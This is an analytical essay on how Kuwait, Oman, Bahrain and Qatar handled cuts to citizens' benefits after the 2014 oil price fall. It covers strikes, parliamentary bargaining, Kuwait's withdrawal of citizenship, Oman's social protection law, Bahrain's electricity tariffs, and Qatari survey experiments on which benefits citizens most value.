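The government planned to put public employees on a new payroll scheme, which the oil unions expected to reduce their members' pay and benefits. The unions demanded an exemption for the country's 20,000 oil workers, according to Al Bawaba's *Kuwait’s oil and gas workers end strike*. On 17 April thousands of Kuwaiti oil and gas workers went on strike, but foreign workers in the industry did not join them.

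MEED's *Kuwait cuts oil output amid workers strike* (2016) reports that crude production fell from 2.7 million barrels a day to 1.1 million when the strike began. By the third day it had recovered to about 1.5 million. Anderson's *Kuwait lost up to $200m during oil strike* (2016) reports that the national oil company kept up exports by drawing on about 12 million barrels in storage, and that official sources put the cost of the strike at $175 million to $200 million. S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Pumped 32.52 Million Barrels of Crude Oil Per Day in April* (2016) estimates that Kuwait's average output was only 100,000 barrels a day lower in April than in March, a loss over the month of 3 million barrels, or roughly one day's normal production.

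The union called off the strike after three days "in honor of" the emir, DW reported, and declared it a success, though the union had no written concession. The emir's court denied that he had spoken to any union official, and the acting oil minister, Anas al-Saleh, said only that the authorities had not yet decided on oil workers' pay. But the assembly never passed the new pay scheme. The strike probably made the government more cautious, but reluctance in the assembly could have stopped the scheme anyway.

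The strikers had leverage because they worked in the one industry that paid for everything else. They cut the country's oil production by more than half within hours, which teachers or clerks could not have done. They were striking over their own pay, unlike the Nigerian unions that struck in 2012 over a fuel subsidy everyone used.

### An electricity law that spared citizens' homes

In the same month, the assembly approved the first general rise in electricity and water charges in about fifty years, but it exempted citizens' homes. When the new rates took effect in 2017, the price of electricity in apartment blocks, where most foreigners live, rose from 2 to 5 fils per kWh, while the price in houses that citizens occupied stayed at 2 fils.

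Foreigners made up about 70% of the population but had no vote. Even so, the exemption probably gave up much of the possible saving, because large air-conditioned houses use a lot of power. It also gave their owners no new reason to use less.

### The petrol dispute

On 1 August 2016 the cabinet decided, without asking the assembly, to raise petrol prices by about 40% to 80%, depending on the grade, from 1 September. The cheapest grade went from 60 to 85 fils (28 US cents) a litre. Assembly members held an emergency session and argued that the government should compensate citizens.

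Nawaf al-Fuzai, a lawyer and former member of the assembly, challenged the decision in court. He argued that the price rise "should have come through a bill from parliament" (Gulf News, *Kuwaiti court scraps petrol price hike*). On 28 September an administrative court ruled the increase illegal. But it refused to suspend the new prices during the appeal, Kuwait Times reported, so drivers kept paying them. In April 2017 the appeals court found that the cabinet had acted within its powers (ConstitutionNet, *Increase of petrol prices was constitutional says Kuwait's Appeals Court*, 2017). Alaska's supreme court likewise declined that year to restore a benefit the state had cut.

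Lawmakers had meanwhile negotiated a compromise. On 5 October the speaker, Marzouq al-Ghanim, announced that every citizen with a driving licence would receive 75 litres of free petrol a month, and that the government would review the price monthly in line with the world market (The New Arab, *Kuwait to compensate citizens for petrol price hike*). At the new price, 75 litres of the cheapest grade were worth 6.4 dinars, enough to offset the 25-fils-per-litre increase on 255 litres. A citizen who used less than that each month would have spent less on petrol than before September, and a household with several drivers could have claimed several allowances. Foreigners would have paid the full increase.

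Eleven days later the emir, Sabah al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly. The Jordan Times' *Kuwait Emir dissolves parliament over fuel price dispute* (2016) links the decision to the dispute, though his decree cited regional security and did not mention petrol. There is little sign that citizens ever received the free litres.

In the election on 26 November, opposition candidates and their allies won 24 of the 50 elected seats. Several groups ran again after boycotting the previous two elections, and many candidates had campaigned against austerity. They did not get the petrol price rise reversed. But the assembly served its full four years, the only one since 2006 to do so, and it made further fiscal measures much harder. Kuwait had agreed with its neighbours to introduce VAT, but still had none when the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

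The assembly also refused to renew the government's authority to borrow, which ran out in 2017. In 2020 the finance minister warned that within months the government might not have enough cash to pay salaries. Kuwait had one of the world's largest investment funds, but the law reserved most of it for future generations. The government covered the shortfall by moving assets between its own funds.

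| Channel in 2016 | Immediate result | Position when parliament was suspended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike by oil workers | No change to oil pay, and no written promise | No new public pay scheme |
| Assembly vote on power and water charges | Exemption for citizens' homes | Citizens' houses still paid 2 fils per kWh |
| Court case over petrol | A ruling against the increase, without suspending it | No gain, because the appeals court overturned the ruling |
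| Talks between lawmakers and the cabinet | A promise of 75 free litres a month | Higher petrol prices, with little sign of the free litres |
| General election | Large opposition gains | No VAT and no new borrowing law |

The assembly had the most influence over measures that required a law. It could protect citizens from higher electricity charges and new taxes because these could not take effect without its vote, whereas the cabinet raised the petrol price by itself and members could only bargain afterwards. Even so, the government was cautious about raising petrol prices. The two most common grades still cost 85 and 105 fils in 2025, the prices set in 2016, so they had become cheaper relative to most other goods.

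Public pay and cheap household electricity lasted well beyond five years after the 2014 shock. Voters' power is one possible reason, but Kuwait's savings also made deep cuts less urgent. The assembly members who protected benefits from cuts also blocked government borrowing, which was one way to pay for those benefits. This made the savings harder to use, and in 2020 it brought the government closer to missing the payroll than the oil price alone would have done.

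### After May 2024

On 10 May 2024 Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who had come to power the previous December, dissolved a newly elected assembly before it had met. He also suspended seven articles of the constitution for up to four years, including the one that required the assembly's consent to laws. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* attributes the decision to years of deadlock between cabinets and assembly members, and to the assembly's role in approving a crown prince. The deficit in the fiscal year that began in April 2024 was only about 1 billion dinars, so a sudden shortage of money was not the cause. This makes it somewhat more useful to compare benefits before and after the suspension.

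The government soon regained the power to borrow, which it had lacked since 2017. A decree of March 2025 allowed it to owe up to 30 billion dinars (about $97 billion) and to take loans of up to fifty years. *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5 years!* (Arab Times, November 2026) discussed the prospect of further borrowing. The government must have borrowed nearly all of that $25 billion after the decree, because it had no authority to issue new debt in the years before.

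The government also introduced taxes and charges by decree. From January 2025, large multinational companies had to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in Kuwait. Foreign residents later faced higher residency and health insurance fees. Citizens mainly noticed higher traffic fines; the fine for using a phone while driving rose from 5 dinars to 75. The added revenue was small compared with the deficit. In 2025/26, non-oil revenue rose by 6.3%, or roughly 170 million dinars, while the deficit was 7.14 billion dinars.

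Citizens kept most of their benefits despite that deficit. Government revenue fell by a quarter in 2025/26, to 9.7% below forecast, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*. Spending still rose by 2.1%. The 2026/27 budget continued to pay for subsidised basic goods and ration cards, according to Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026). But cheap electricity had become less reliable, and Kuwait imposed planned power cuts in the summer of 2024 and again in 2025 because demand had outgrown its power stations. Low prices had encouraged that demand, while years of project delays had held back supply.

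On 1 September 2026 the government went further and gave itself access to the Future Generations Fund, the long-term savings it had left alone even in 2020. Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026) reports that loans in any year may not exceed the fund's average annual return over the previous five years, that total loans may not exceed 10% of its net assets, and that only a law can write them off. Outside estimates put the total assets of the Kuwait Investment Authority, which manages the fund, at around $1 trillion. If most of that belongs to the fund, the 10% limit would allow loans approaching $100 billion, or about four years of deficits like the one in 2025/26. But the cabinet can now make laws by decree without the assembly, so it could presumably raise the limit the same way it set it.

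Benefits therefore survived at least the first two and a half years without the parliament that had defended them. This could mean that parliament had mattered less than the events of 2016 suggested, and that Kuwait's rulers would have protected most benefits anyway. But suspending parliament also removed the obstacle to borrowing, and a government that can borrow has less need to cut. Because the loss of parliament's protection and the easier borrowing came together, their effects cannot be separated by comparing the periods before and after the suspension.

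It is also too early to tell whether suspending parliament will lead to cuts in benefits. The suspension runs until 2028, and the government may be avoiding unpopular cuts while it expects to face voters again. The 2025/26 accounts also cover only the first weeks of the war with Iran. If cuts follow, citizens will have fewer ways to resist them. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* reports that courts sentenced several former members of parliament to prison in 2025 for offences that included demanding its return. Gatherings of more than twenty people need a permit.

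### Fewer citizens with the same benefits

The largest losses since 2024 have come from a different policy, the withdrawal of citizenship. The government began withdrawing it on a scale unprecedented in Kuwait in March 2024, while the assembly was dissolved before an election. This changes who can claim benefits, but not the benefits themselves.

Interior minister Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah put the number of citizenship withdrawals at close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped regularly publishing figures the next month. The Newsroom Initiative, a media group that tracks names in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. An unnamed Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could be 250,000 to 300,000 if it included wives, children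 and grandchildren whose citizenship depended on a relative's, though this estimate is much less certain than the gazette count. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports that withdrawals have continued, with more than 2,000 in one announcement in June 2026, 415 in October and 33 on 6 December.

Officials say they are correcting fraud, forgery and irregular grants, and enforcing Kuwait's ban on dual nationality. Some cases fit this description. Investigators found that one man had registered 74 fake children and grandchildren, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships*. But most of the people in the gazette had obtained citizenship legally. The biggest group is women who became Kuwaiti by marrying citizens, often after giving up another nationality. The Newsroom Initiative counted 31,703 of them in the eight weeks to 8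 February 2025 alone.

In August 2025 the social affairs ministry promised to treat these women "as Kuwaiti citizens in all benefits and services" once they had "regularised their status", which meant cooperating with the authorities. In practice, their treatment has been uneven. One man told AFP that his wife, a retired civil servant, had gone without her pension for more than six months, according to The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*. A mother who relied on a state allowance for widows and housewives told New Lines Magazine that she might not be able to pay her rent. A woman who had once been Saudi said officials told her to recover her old nationality if she wanted to be treated as a Kuwaiti, but the Saudi authorities refused to help. Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*, which tells her story, also reports that no court can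 review the withdrawals of citizenship.

These are individual accounts, mostly from people who hid their names for fear of reprisals, so they cannot show how many women lost money. They do show that women who once received benefits as citizens now receive them at officials' discretion, and could lose them by complaining. The interior minister said privileges would return only to women whose "security file is clean".

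Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye that the campaign was partly a way to keep welfare and public jobs affordable. Even if all 71,059 people in the gazette count had each cost the average 12,400 dinars a year and lost all their benefits, the government would have saved only about 0.9 billion dinars a year, or an eighth of the 2025/26 deficit. The government says many of them keep their salaries, pensions and services, so the real saving should be far smaller, unless the number of dependants who lose citizenship is as large as the academic suggested.

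Control over who votes is at least as plausible a motive. The emir has spoken of returning Kuwait to its "native people", and some Kuwaitis told New Lines Magazine they thought he wanted a weaker parliament or none. An amended law now reserves the vote for Kuwaitis "by origin" and permanently classes the descendants of naturalised citizens as naturalised. Many of them belong to Bedouin families, who had become the main source of opposition members of parliament. If the assembly returns in 2028 under this law, some people who still receive every benefit will be unable to vote to protect those benefits.

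## Oman and Bahrain: cuts in the Gulf states with the least oil money

Oman and Bahrain export less oil and gas than the other Gulf monarchies, and neither had a savings fund like Kuwait's when prices fell in 2014. The table compares them with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 2017. The revenue figures are rough estimates of each government's oil and gas income per citizen.

| Country | Oil and gas revenue per citizen, 2017 | Government debt, 2017 (share of GDP) |
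|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | about $34,000 | about 20% |
| Oman | about $6,500 | 40% |
| Bahrain | about $6,500 | almost 90% |
| Saudi Arabia | about $5,700 | 17% |

Oman and Bahrain had at least as much oil income per citizen as Saudi Arabia, but much less in savings. Saudi Arabia's central bank held over $700 billion in foreign reserves in 2014. Oman had saved a few tens of billions, and Bahrain's central bank held about $6 billion. In 2016 Oman's budget deficit reached about a fifth of GDP, and Bahrain's was nearly as large.

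Oman and Bahrain had both raised petrol prices by January 2016, but so had much richer Gulf states. Their lack of savings mattered more later. By 2019 all three big rating agencies rated Oman's bonds below investment grade, and Bahrain had needed a bailout from its neighbours.

### Oman: protests and promised jobs

Sultan Qaboos, who had built up Oman's schools and clinics after 1970, faced large protests in February 2011. Demonstrators in the port of Sohar and other towns demanded work, better pay and an end to corruption, and police killed at least one of them. The sultan dismissed about a dozen ministers and promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly allowance of 150 rials ($390) for registered job seekers. Other Gulf states pledged billions of dollars in aid to Oman and Bahrain that year (Middle East Institute, 2018).

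Oman's government created public jobs on a large scale, but many went to people who already had work. Ennis and Al-Saqri (2021), in *Oil price collapse and the political economy of the post-2014 economic adjustment*, report that Omanis resigned from private firms to compete for the new posts. The share of private-sector jobs held by Omanis fell from 16% in 2010 to under 12% by the end of 2012, so the number of people who moved from unemployment into work must have been well below 50,000. The allowance for job seekers did not become permanent.

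The next dispute was over petrol. In January 2016 the government raised the price by 23% and began to adjust it every month. In February 2017 people protested outside the oil ministry over what they saw as a 75% rise in a year, and the cabinet capped the price the same week. That December the government replaced the cap with a subsidy card meant for the poor. Citizens who earned less than 600 rials a month could buy up to 200 litres a month at 180 baisa (0.18 rials, or 47 US cents) a litre. At a pump price of 220 baisa, the full allowance saved a driver 8 rials a month. By June 2018 the government had raised the income limit to 950 rials, which made around 69% of the working population eligible.

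Young graduates began protesting for jobs again in late 2017, and demonstrations outside the manpower ministry continued into January 2018. The government promised 25,000 jobs in the early months of 2018, but this time it expected private employers to provide many of them. It barred companies from recruiting foreigners in 87 occupations, at first for six months, and by May it had penalised 161 companies that employed no Omanis. Officials later said that hiring had passed the target, but they counted everyone hired, without subtracting those who left a job or took over someone else's.

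Qaboos died in January 2020, and his cousin Haitham bin Tariq succeeded him. On 23 May 2021, five weeks after Oman introduced VAT, unemployed people and laid-off workers gathered in Sohar. The protests spread to several other towns, and police used tear gas and made arrests. Within days Haitham ordered the creation of up to 32,000 full-time and part-time jobs, about 12,000 of them in government. The state would also pay 200 rials a month for two years towards the wages of Omanis starting their first private-sector job. The labour ministry's later hiring totals combined new posts with replacements and training places, so they are a poor guide to how many of the 32,000 jobs still existed a year later.

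Each wave of protest won a promise of jobs within days or weeks, but the terms of those jobs became less generous. In 2011 most were permanent government posts, while by 2021 many were part-time, temporary or in private firms, which can dismiss people more easily. The protests recurred because Oman has a young population, with new graduates each year who gained nothing from the previous round of hiring.

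Ennis and Al-Saqri argue that Oman's government faced conflicting pressure from its creditors and its citizens, and that it tended to reverse even minor austerity measures when people objected. The petrol cap and the repeated delays to VAT fit this argument. But their figures also show that total spending fell by about a fifth, from 15.2 billion rials in 2014 to 12.3 billion in 2017, with development spending falling somewhat faster than day-to-day spending. The government could evidently make large cuts, provided they did not visibly raise consumer prices.

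### Oman's taxes and the social protection law

Oman planned to introduce VAT alongside Saudi Arabia in 2018 but waited until 16 April 2021. The rate was 5%, and the sultan extended the list of untaxed foods to 488 items before the tax began. In January 2021 the government also started raising household electricity and water charges, aiming to end most of the subsidy by 2025, but it later spread the increases over about ten years. In November 2021 it capped petrol prices at their October level, and it renewed the cap in the following years.

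Sultan Haitham decreed a social protection law in July 2023. Since January 2024 a new Social Protection Fund has paid 10 rials ($26) a month for every Omani child under 18 and 115 rials a month to every Omani aged 60 or over, whatever the family's income. The fund also pays separate benefits to disabled people, widows and orphans, and poor households can apply for an income-based supplement. At the current rate, benefits for roughly 1.3 million children cost about 156 million rials a year.

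Oman's child benefit gives a family with three children 30 rials a month, as much as the family would pay in VAT on 600 rials of taxed purchases. For many families the benefit therefore offsets the tax, although it began almost three years after the tax did. Saudi Arabia compensated its citizens sooner, but its payments, unlike Oman's, are not universal.

The law turned some of what Omanis receive into a legal right. Before 2024, poor families depended on a means-tested allowance from the social development ministry, and the sultan ordered other help during crises. A parent whose claim is refused can now cite a published sum and a rule about who qualifies. The right gives less protection against spending cuts, because the sultan could change the law with another decree. The Shura Council, which citizens elect, and the State Council, which the sultan appoints, can review bills and propose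 changes, but neither can overrule him.

The new benefits also left most of the discretionary ones in place. The petrol cap, the electricity discounts and the hiring drives still depend on the sultan or his cabinet. The law as issued did not include a universal payment for young people looking for a first job, who had led the protests. It provided for children and pensioners, who had not protested, so it looks more like a planned reform than a concession to the people the government had most reason to fear. The benefits will not be five years old until 2029, and so far Oman has paid them in years when it had money.

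In June 2025 Oman became the first Gulf monarchy to adopt a personal income tax. From January 2028 people will pay 5% on annual income above 42,000 rials ($109,000). Officials expect about 1% of the population to pay the tax, and said the money would help fund social protection. The tax is unlikely to give ordinary Omanis leverage over the government. Far more of them pay VAT, and the government introduced it without giving their representatives any control over the budget.

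### Bahrain: cash for meat and a rescue by neighbours

Bahrain's ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni, while most citizens are probably Shia. In February 2011 masses of protesters, mainly Shia, demanded an elected government. The rulers suppressed the protests within weeks, with help from Saudi troops and Emirati police. Dozens of people died. Bahrain kept its elected lower house of parliament, but the largest Shia party, al-Wifaq, withdrew from it, and a court dissolved the party in 2016.

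Bahrain's first cut to a household benefit was to its meat subsidy. The state had kept the price of imported lamb and beef at about 1 dinar ($2.65) a kilogram, and prices more than doubled when the subsidy ended on 1 October 2015. Citizens received monthly compensation of 5 dinars for the head of a household, 3.5 for each other adult and 2.5 for each child. A couple with three young children therefore got 16 dinars a month, enough to cover an increase of 1.5 dinars a kilogram on nearly 11 kilograms of meat. Foreigners, who had also bought the subsidised meat, received no compensation. Bahrain replaced a price subsidy with cash two years before Saudi Arabia did, though on a much smaller scale.

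In January 2016 Bahrain's government raised fuel prices by up to 60% with nine hours' notice and without consulting parliament. Members moved to question the finance minister. According to Gengler (2016), in *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, the interior minister visited them and expressed astonishment that they were a bigger obstacle than ordinary citizens. Parliament soon changed its rules to require a three-quarters majority for questioning a minister. By contrast, Kuwait's assembly was bargaining for free petrol later that year.

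By 2018 investors doubted that Bahrain could repay its debts. That October Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait agreed to lend it $10 billion interest-free. This was about $14,000 per citizen, or more than two years of oil revenue at the 2017 level. In return Bahrain adopted a Fiscal Balance Program to balance its budget by 2022. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Countries Reiterate Support for Bahrain's Fiscal Program* reports that the three lenders' finance ministers met their Bahraini counterpart in 2021 to review progress.

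The programme included early retirement for thousands of public employees and a 5% VAT from January 2019, which Bahrain raised to 10% in January 2022. But Bahrain postponed its target for a balanced budget from 2022 to 2024 because of the pandemic, then missed it again. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 26/023* (2026), the deficit rose to 11% of GDP in 2024.

### The dispute over power bills

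In 2025 the government proposed further cuts and spent months negotiating with parliamentary leaders. It dropped a proposal to raise VAT again. According to ORF Middle East, a research institute, it also discussed raising electricity and water prices for everyone and compensating citizens with cash, but members of parliament opposed the plan. They may have reasoned that a cash payment is easier to cut later or to limit to the poor. The government was also reluctant to add to its spending.

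Bahrain's cabinet approved the final package on 29 December, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *HRH the Crown Prince and Prime Minister chairs the weekly Cabinet Meeting* (2025). It included a 10% tax on the profits of larger local companies, planned for 2027, and higher gas prices for factories. A committee would set fuel prices every month, and the next day regular petrol rose from 140 to 220 fils (0.14 to 0.22 dinars) a litre. Low-income families would receive larger allowances.

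Bahrain raised electricity prices for citizens' main homes only on use above 5,000 units (kilowatt-hours) a month. According to rates published in Gulf Daily News, a Bahraini newspaper, the price of each unit above that level doubled from 16 to 32 fils, while the first 3,000 units still cost 3 fils each and the next 2,000 cost 9 fils each. Foreigners and businesses pay 32 fils for every unit, up from 29. For 5,000 units a month, a foreign household now pays 160 dinars and a Bahraini family in its main home pays 27.

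The higher charge above 5,000 units affected few families in January, but many more would pay it in summer, when air conditioners run all day. The Daily Tribune's *Few Bahraini homes cross power support threshold* reports that 20,115 subsidised accounts exceeded 5,000 units in May 2025 and 73,940 did by September. Members of parliament were most concerned about homes where several generations share one meter, often because they are waiting for government housing. These households can use a lot of power even if no one in them is well off.

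In early 2026 Munir Seroor and four other MPs proposed extending the 9-fils price to 7,000 units and giving extended families separate meters or a larger allowance (The Daily Tribune's *MP Seroor Pushes to Lift ‘Second Tier’ Power Cap to 7,000 kWh*). On 2 February the cabinet agreed to charge 16 fils instead of 32 for units between 5,000 and 7,000, according to Bahrain's Prime Minister's Office. Families had paid 16 fils for these units in 2025. The table shows the monthly electricity bill for a citizen's main home under each version, before tax and fees.

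| Units used in a month | 2025 | January 2026 | After the February concession | What Seroor proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27 dinars | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 7,000 | 59 dinars | 91 | 59 | 45 |
| 9,000 | 91 dinars | 155 | 123 | 109 |

Members had therefore cancelled the increase for families using up to 7,000 units and halved it for those using 9,000, but had not won the lower price they asked for. They made less progress on extended families. The cabinet had promised in December to take these households into account, yet in July members and local councillors were still asking for an extra subsidised band for them, Gulf Daily News reports. In October six members asked for a parliamentary inquiry into meters, tariffs and the treatment of extended families, according to the Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al-Khaleej.

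Despite low prices, the electricity authority disconnected 6,640 Bahraini homes for unpaid bills between November 2025 and February 2026, according to The Daily Tribune's *MP calls for review after 6,640 power cuts*.

### Did sectarian division prevent joint opposition?

Gengler tried to explain why Bahrainis protested so little against the cuts of 2015 and 2016. They were poorer than Kuwaitis and lost more, yet they mostly complained on social media, while Kuwait's oil workers went on strike. Both countries had active civil societies, elected parliaments and a mix of Sunni and Shia citizens.

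His explanation begins with the 2011 uprising. Bahrain's rulers portrayed it as a Shia plot backed by Iran, and many Sunnis came to see any opposition as treason. Sunnis receive a disproportionate share of state benefits, so cuts to public pay and subsidies would hurt them most. A Sunni protest would also have worried the rulers more than a Shia one, because the two communities might have joined forces. But Sunnis were reluctant to do anything that looked like Shia activism, and some blamed the deficit on the uprising and on Iran. Shia citizens had learned that protest was futile and that they could lose their freedom or citizenship for it. Electoral districts drawn along sectarian lines made it harder for candidates who appealed to both groups to win seats.

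Gengler argues more generally that fear helps Gulf rulers keep support with smaller benefits, because people who value order will accept less in return, much as Rivlin suggested. He tested this with surveys in four countries, including 1,200 interviews in Bahrain from 2013. Among Bahrainis who named stability as the country's top priority, satisfaction with household finances had no statistical link to trust in state institutions. Among those who did not rank stability first or second, people satisfied with their finances were much more likely to trust the state than those who were dissatisfied.

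This fits the argument, but only about a quarter of Bahrainis named stability as their top priority, compared with three-quarters of Kuwaitis. On that measure, Kuwaitis should have been quieter than Bahrainis. Bahrainis who put stability first also viewed the state less favourably, other things being equal. The survey predates the cuts and did not record whether respondents were Sunni or Shia, so it cannot show that Sunnis in particular accepted austerity out of fear of Shia. Gengler relies on an interview with one former member of parliament for the claim that Sunnis blamed Iran and the uprising for the deficit.

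The comparison with Kuwait is more persuasive than the survey, but it does not separate the effects of sectarian division from those of repression. Bahrain had jailed opposition leaders and stripped hundreds of people of citizenship, and a strike there would have been far more dangerous than in Kuwait in 2016. Repression alone could explain why most Shia did not protest. Sectarian division helps explain why Sunnis, who had less to fear from the police and more to lose from the cuts, did not protest either. The cash for meat may also have given people less reason to protest.

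Members of parliament have since cooperated over household bills. In 2026 they unanimously backed a proposal for automatic alerts when a home reaches the most expensive tariff band, Gulf Daily News reports. This is weak evidence against Gengler, because a 2018 law bars former members of al-Wifaq and other dissolved parties from standing for election. The remaining members can cooperate over a tariff without raising the question of who should govern.

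### Outside money and citizens' homes

Bahrain has been in much deeper financial trouble than Oman, yet it has protected citizens' homes more fully from higher electricity prices. In 2021 Oman raised the lowest household price, including for citizens, from 10 to 12 baisa (about 3 US cents) per unit. A Bahraini family still pays less than one cent for each of its first 3,000 units. According to The Daily Tribune's *WHAT’S NEXT ON PARLIAMENT’S AGENDA?*, Bahrain's electricity subsidy cost 175 million dinars in 2024. That was about a third of the cost of supplying the country's power.

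Bahrain could afford this partly because its neighbours were willing to pay. Much of its oil revenue comes from Abu Safah, an offshore field that Saudi Arabia operates and shares with it. Gulf rulers also have political reasons to keep the Al Khalifa in power, since a second uprising could spread to Saudi Arabia's Shia areas. Oman received much less help after 2014, including a reported $1 billion from Qatar in 2020. It had to rely mainly on bond investors, who had no interest in the sultan's popularity, and on its own cuts.

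Both governments repressed dissent, but to different degrees. Omani police broke up protests and courts jailed critics, but the sultans usually also offered jobs or money within days. Bahrain's rulers made some concessions too, but they had dismantled the organised opposition before most of the cuts began, so fear of protest alone is a weaker explanation for their caution over household tariffs. They may worry more about loyal Sunni supporters who resent their bills than about demonstrators.

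The war of 2026 widened the fiscal gap between the two countries. Oman's oil ports lie outside the Strait of Hormuz, so it could keep exporting at higher prices. Arab News' *Fitch revises Oman’s credit outlook to positive, affirms BBB- rating* (2026) reports a forecast budget surplus of 0.8% of GDP for 2026, with debt falling to 29.9%. Bahrain lies inside the strait and came under Iranian attack. AGSI's *Bahrain’s Familiar Economic Predicament* (2026) cites estimates of a deficit of 12.3% of GDP and debt of 162.8%.

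In April the central bank of the United Arab Emirates agreed to a $5.4 billion currency swap that gives Bahrain access to emergency funds. In October الاقتصادية reported that more Gulf aid was likely, led by the Emirates, though the amount and timing were unclear. AGSI expects that new aid may carry stricter conditions than before. The electricity subsidy for citizens' homes would be an obvious target, because in December 2025 Bahrain's cabinet only postponed changes to it until it had studied them further.

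## Qatar: which benefits citizens would keep, and what was cut in 2026

Kuwait and Bahrain both spared citizens' homes from higher electricity prices, but this is only indirect evidence of what citizens value most. In Qatar, researchers asked citizens to choose between benefits. Ten years later, a sudden loss of gas income forced the government to choose what to cut.

Qatar has roughly 350,000 citizens in a population of 3.2 million, and in 2018 its oil and gas exports were worth more than $175,000 per citizen. Citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling, health care, electricity and water. Many also receive public jobs, building land and allowances. They have little formal say over these benefits. Qatar has held only one national election for its legislature, the Shura Council, in 2021. After a referendum in 2024, the emir went back to appointing all the members.

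### How the surveys worked

*Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) reports on two national telephone surveys of Qatari citizens. The first reached 812 people in early 2016, when oil fell to about $27 a barrel. The second reached 788 in early 2017, after the government announced measures to reduce its first deficit in 15 years. The researchers dialled random mobile numbers from the two phone companies that serve 98% of citizens, and the response rate was a little over 50% each time. Several earlier surveys in the Gulf mixed citizens with foreigners or relied on people who joined online panels.

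In 2016, interviewers first asked Qataris directly how essential each of eight benefits was to an oil-rich Gulf state, on a scale from 0 to 10. Seven averaged between 8.4 and 9.7, and freedom from taxes averaged 7.5. People wanted to keep almost everything, so the answers gave no useful ranking. People can also be tempted to give respectable answers when asked directly, and some Qataris may have been reluctant to say anything that sounded like criticism of the state.

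The same survey therefore included a forced-choice experiment. Interviewers asked people to imagine that the state had to cut spending to recover from a deficit, and then to choose which of two baskets of benefits to keep. Each basket contained two benefits drawn at random from the eight. For example, one might contain free electricity and government job opportunities, and the other free health care and no taxes.

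Somebody who picks the second basket may want the health care, the freedom from tax or both, so little can be learned from a single choice. But each person made three such choices, with new random baskets each time, and the analysis covers about 4,400 baskets offered to 757 people. Free health care appeared alongside every other benefit, and the other contents varied at random, so if people chose baskets with health care more often than baskets without it, health care must be the reason. Because the benefits were combined, a man who thought the state should stop paying towards weddings could also reject a basket with the marriage allowance without having to say so.

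A separate experiment applied the same method to eight areas of government spending, including several that do not directly benefit citizens, such as foreign investment.

### What Qataris chose

The table shows the results for benefits. The first three entries in the last column are straightforward, but the others simplify rules that can be unclear.

| Benefit | Effect on the chance of choosing a basket | Who can get it |
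|---|---|---|
| Free education | +0.13 | Every citizen |
| Free health care | +0.09 | Every citizen |
| Free electricity and water | +0.08 | Every citizen |
| Government job opportunities | +0.04 | Most citizens for junior posts; connections help with senior ones |
| Land allotment | 0.00 | Applicants who win official approval |
| Social allowance | −0.06 | Married citizens in public jobs |
| No taxes | −0.09 | Every citizen |
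| Marriage allowance | −0.18 | Citizens who apply when they marry |

An effect of +0.13 for free education means that people were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a basket that included it. A negative number means that people would usually rather keep something else, not that they disliked the benefit. The effect for government jobs is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In the spending experiment, education and health care each raised the chance by about 0.18. Social insurance and infrastructure (+0.03 each) and defence (+0.02) made little difference. International investment lowered it by 0.10 and culture by 0.11. Involvement in international crises lowered it by 0.24, the largest effect in either experiment. Respondents would have recognised this as Qatar's political and military role in Libya, Egypt and Syria after 2011.

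Both experiments started from the premise that some benefit had to be cut. The 2017 survey let respondents reject that premise. They chose the most acceptable of four ways to close the deficit, assuming each would cost Qataris as a group a similar amount.

| Answer in 2017 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A new tax on goods and services | 30.4% |
| None of them | 27.2% |
| Lower allowances for citizens | 23.4% |
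| Charging citizens for water and electricity | 12.2% |
| Lower salaries for Qataris in public jobs | 6.8% |

Interviewers recorded "none" only when people volunteered it, so the 27.2% is probably an underestimate. Older people were more likely to refuse. Between the ages of 27 and 50, so were people from households below the average income of 45,000 riyals ($12,300) a month, compared with richer people of the same age. Gengler and colleagues suggest that older and poorer citizens, who had gained less from earlier booms, saw no reason to make sacrifices during the bust.

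Support for the new tax rose with income, from an estimated 23% in the poorest quarter of households to 37% in the richest, but did not vary with age.

### Benefits open to all and benefits given by favour

Gengler and colleagues explain these choices by how citizens obtain each benefit. No one needs connections to send a child to a state school or get free electricity. Land, contracts and senior posts are open to all citizens in theory, but in practice they go disproportionately to people with the right family or contacts. A plot of land can be worth far more than years of free electricity, but getting one in Qatar involves appealing directly to the royal court, and many applicants are disappointed. On this account, Qataris know that the system favours the well connected, so they defend the benefits they are sure to receive. This differs from accounts of the rentier bargain that emphasise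 private favours as the way rulers win support.

Freedom from tax fits this explanation poorly, because it ranked second to last even though every citizen enjoys it. Gengler and colleagues suggest that the reason may be loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something one already has more than taking on a new cost. Citizens would then mind a new tax less than the end of free schooling. But loss aversion could equally explain why schools and clinics ranked first, since most families already use them, without assuming that people were thinking about favouritism.

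Loss aversion also explains the 2017 answers on pay better than favouritism does. Cutting public salaries was the least popular choice, although the favouritism account implies that people should have been fairly willing to accept it, since public jobs depend partly on connections. The experiment had asked about job *opportunities*, which matter less to someone who already has a post, whereas the 2017 question was about cutting salaries that people were already receiving. Events elsewhere in the Gulf are also consistent with loss aversion. Kuwait's oil workers went on strike over their own pay, and Saudi public employees got their allowances back within seven months.

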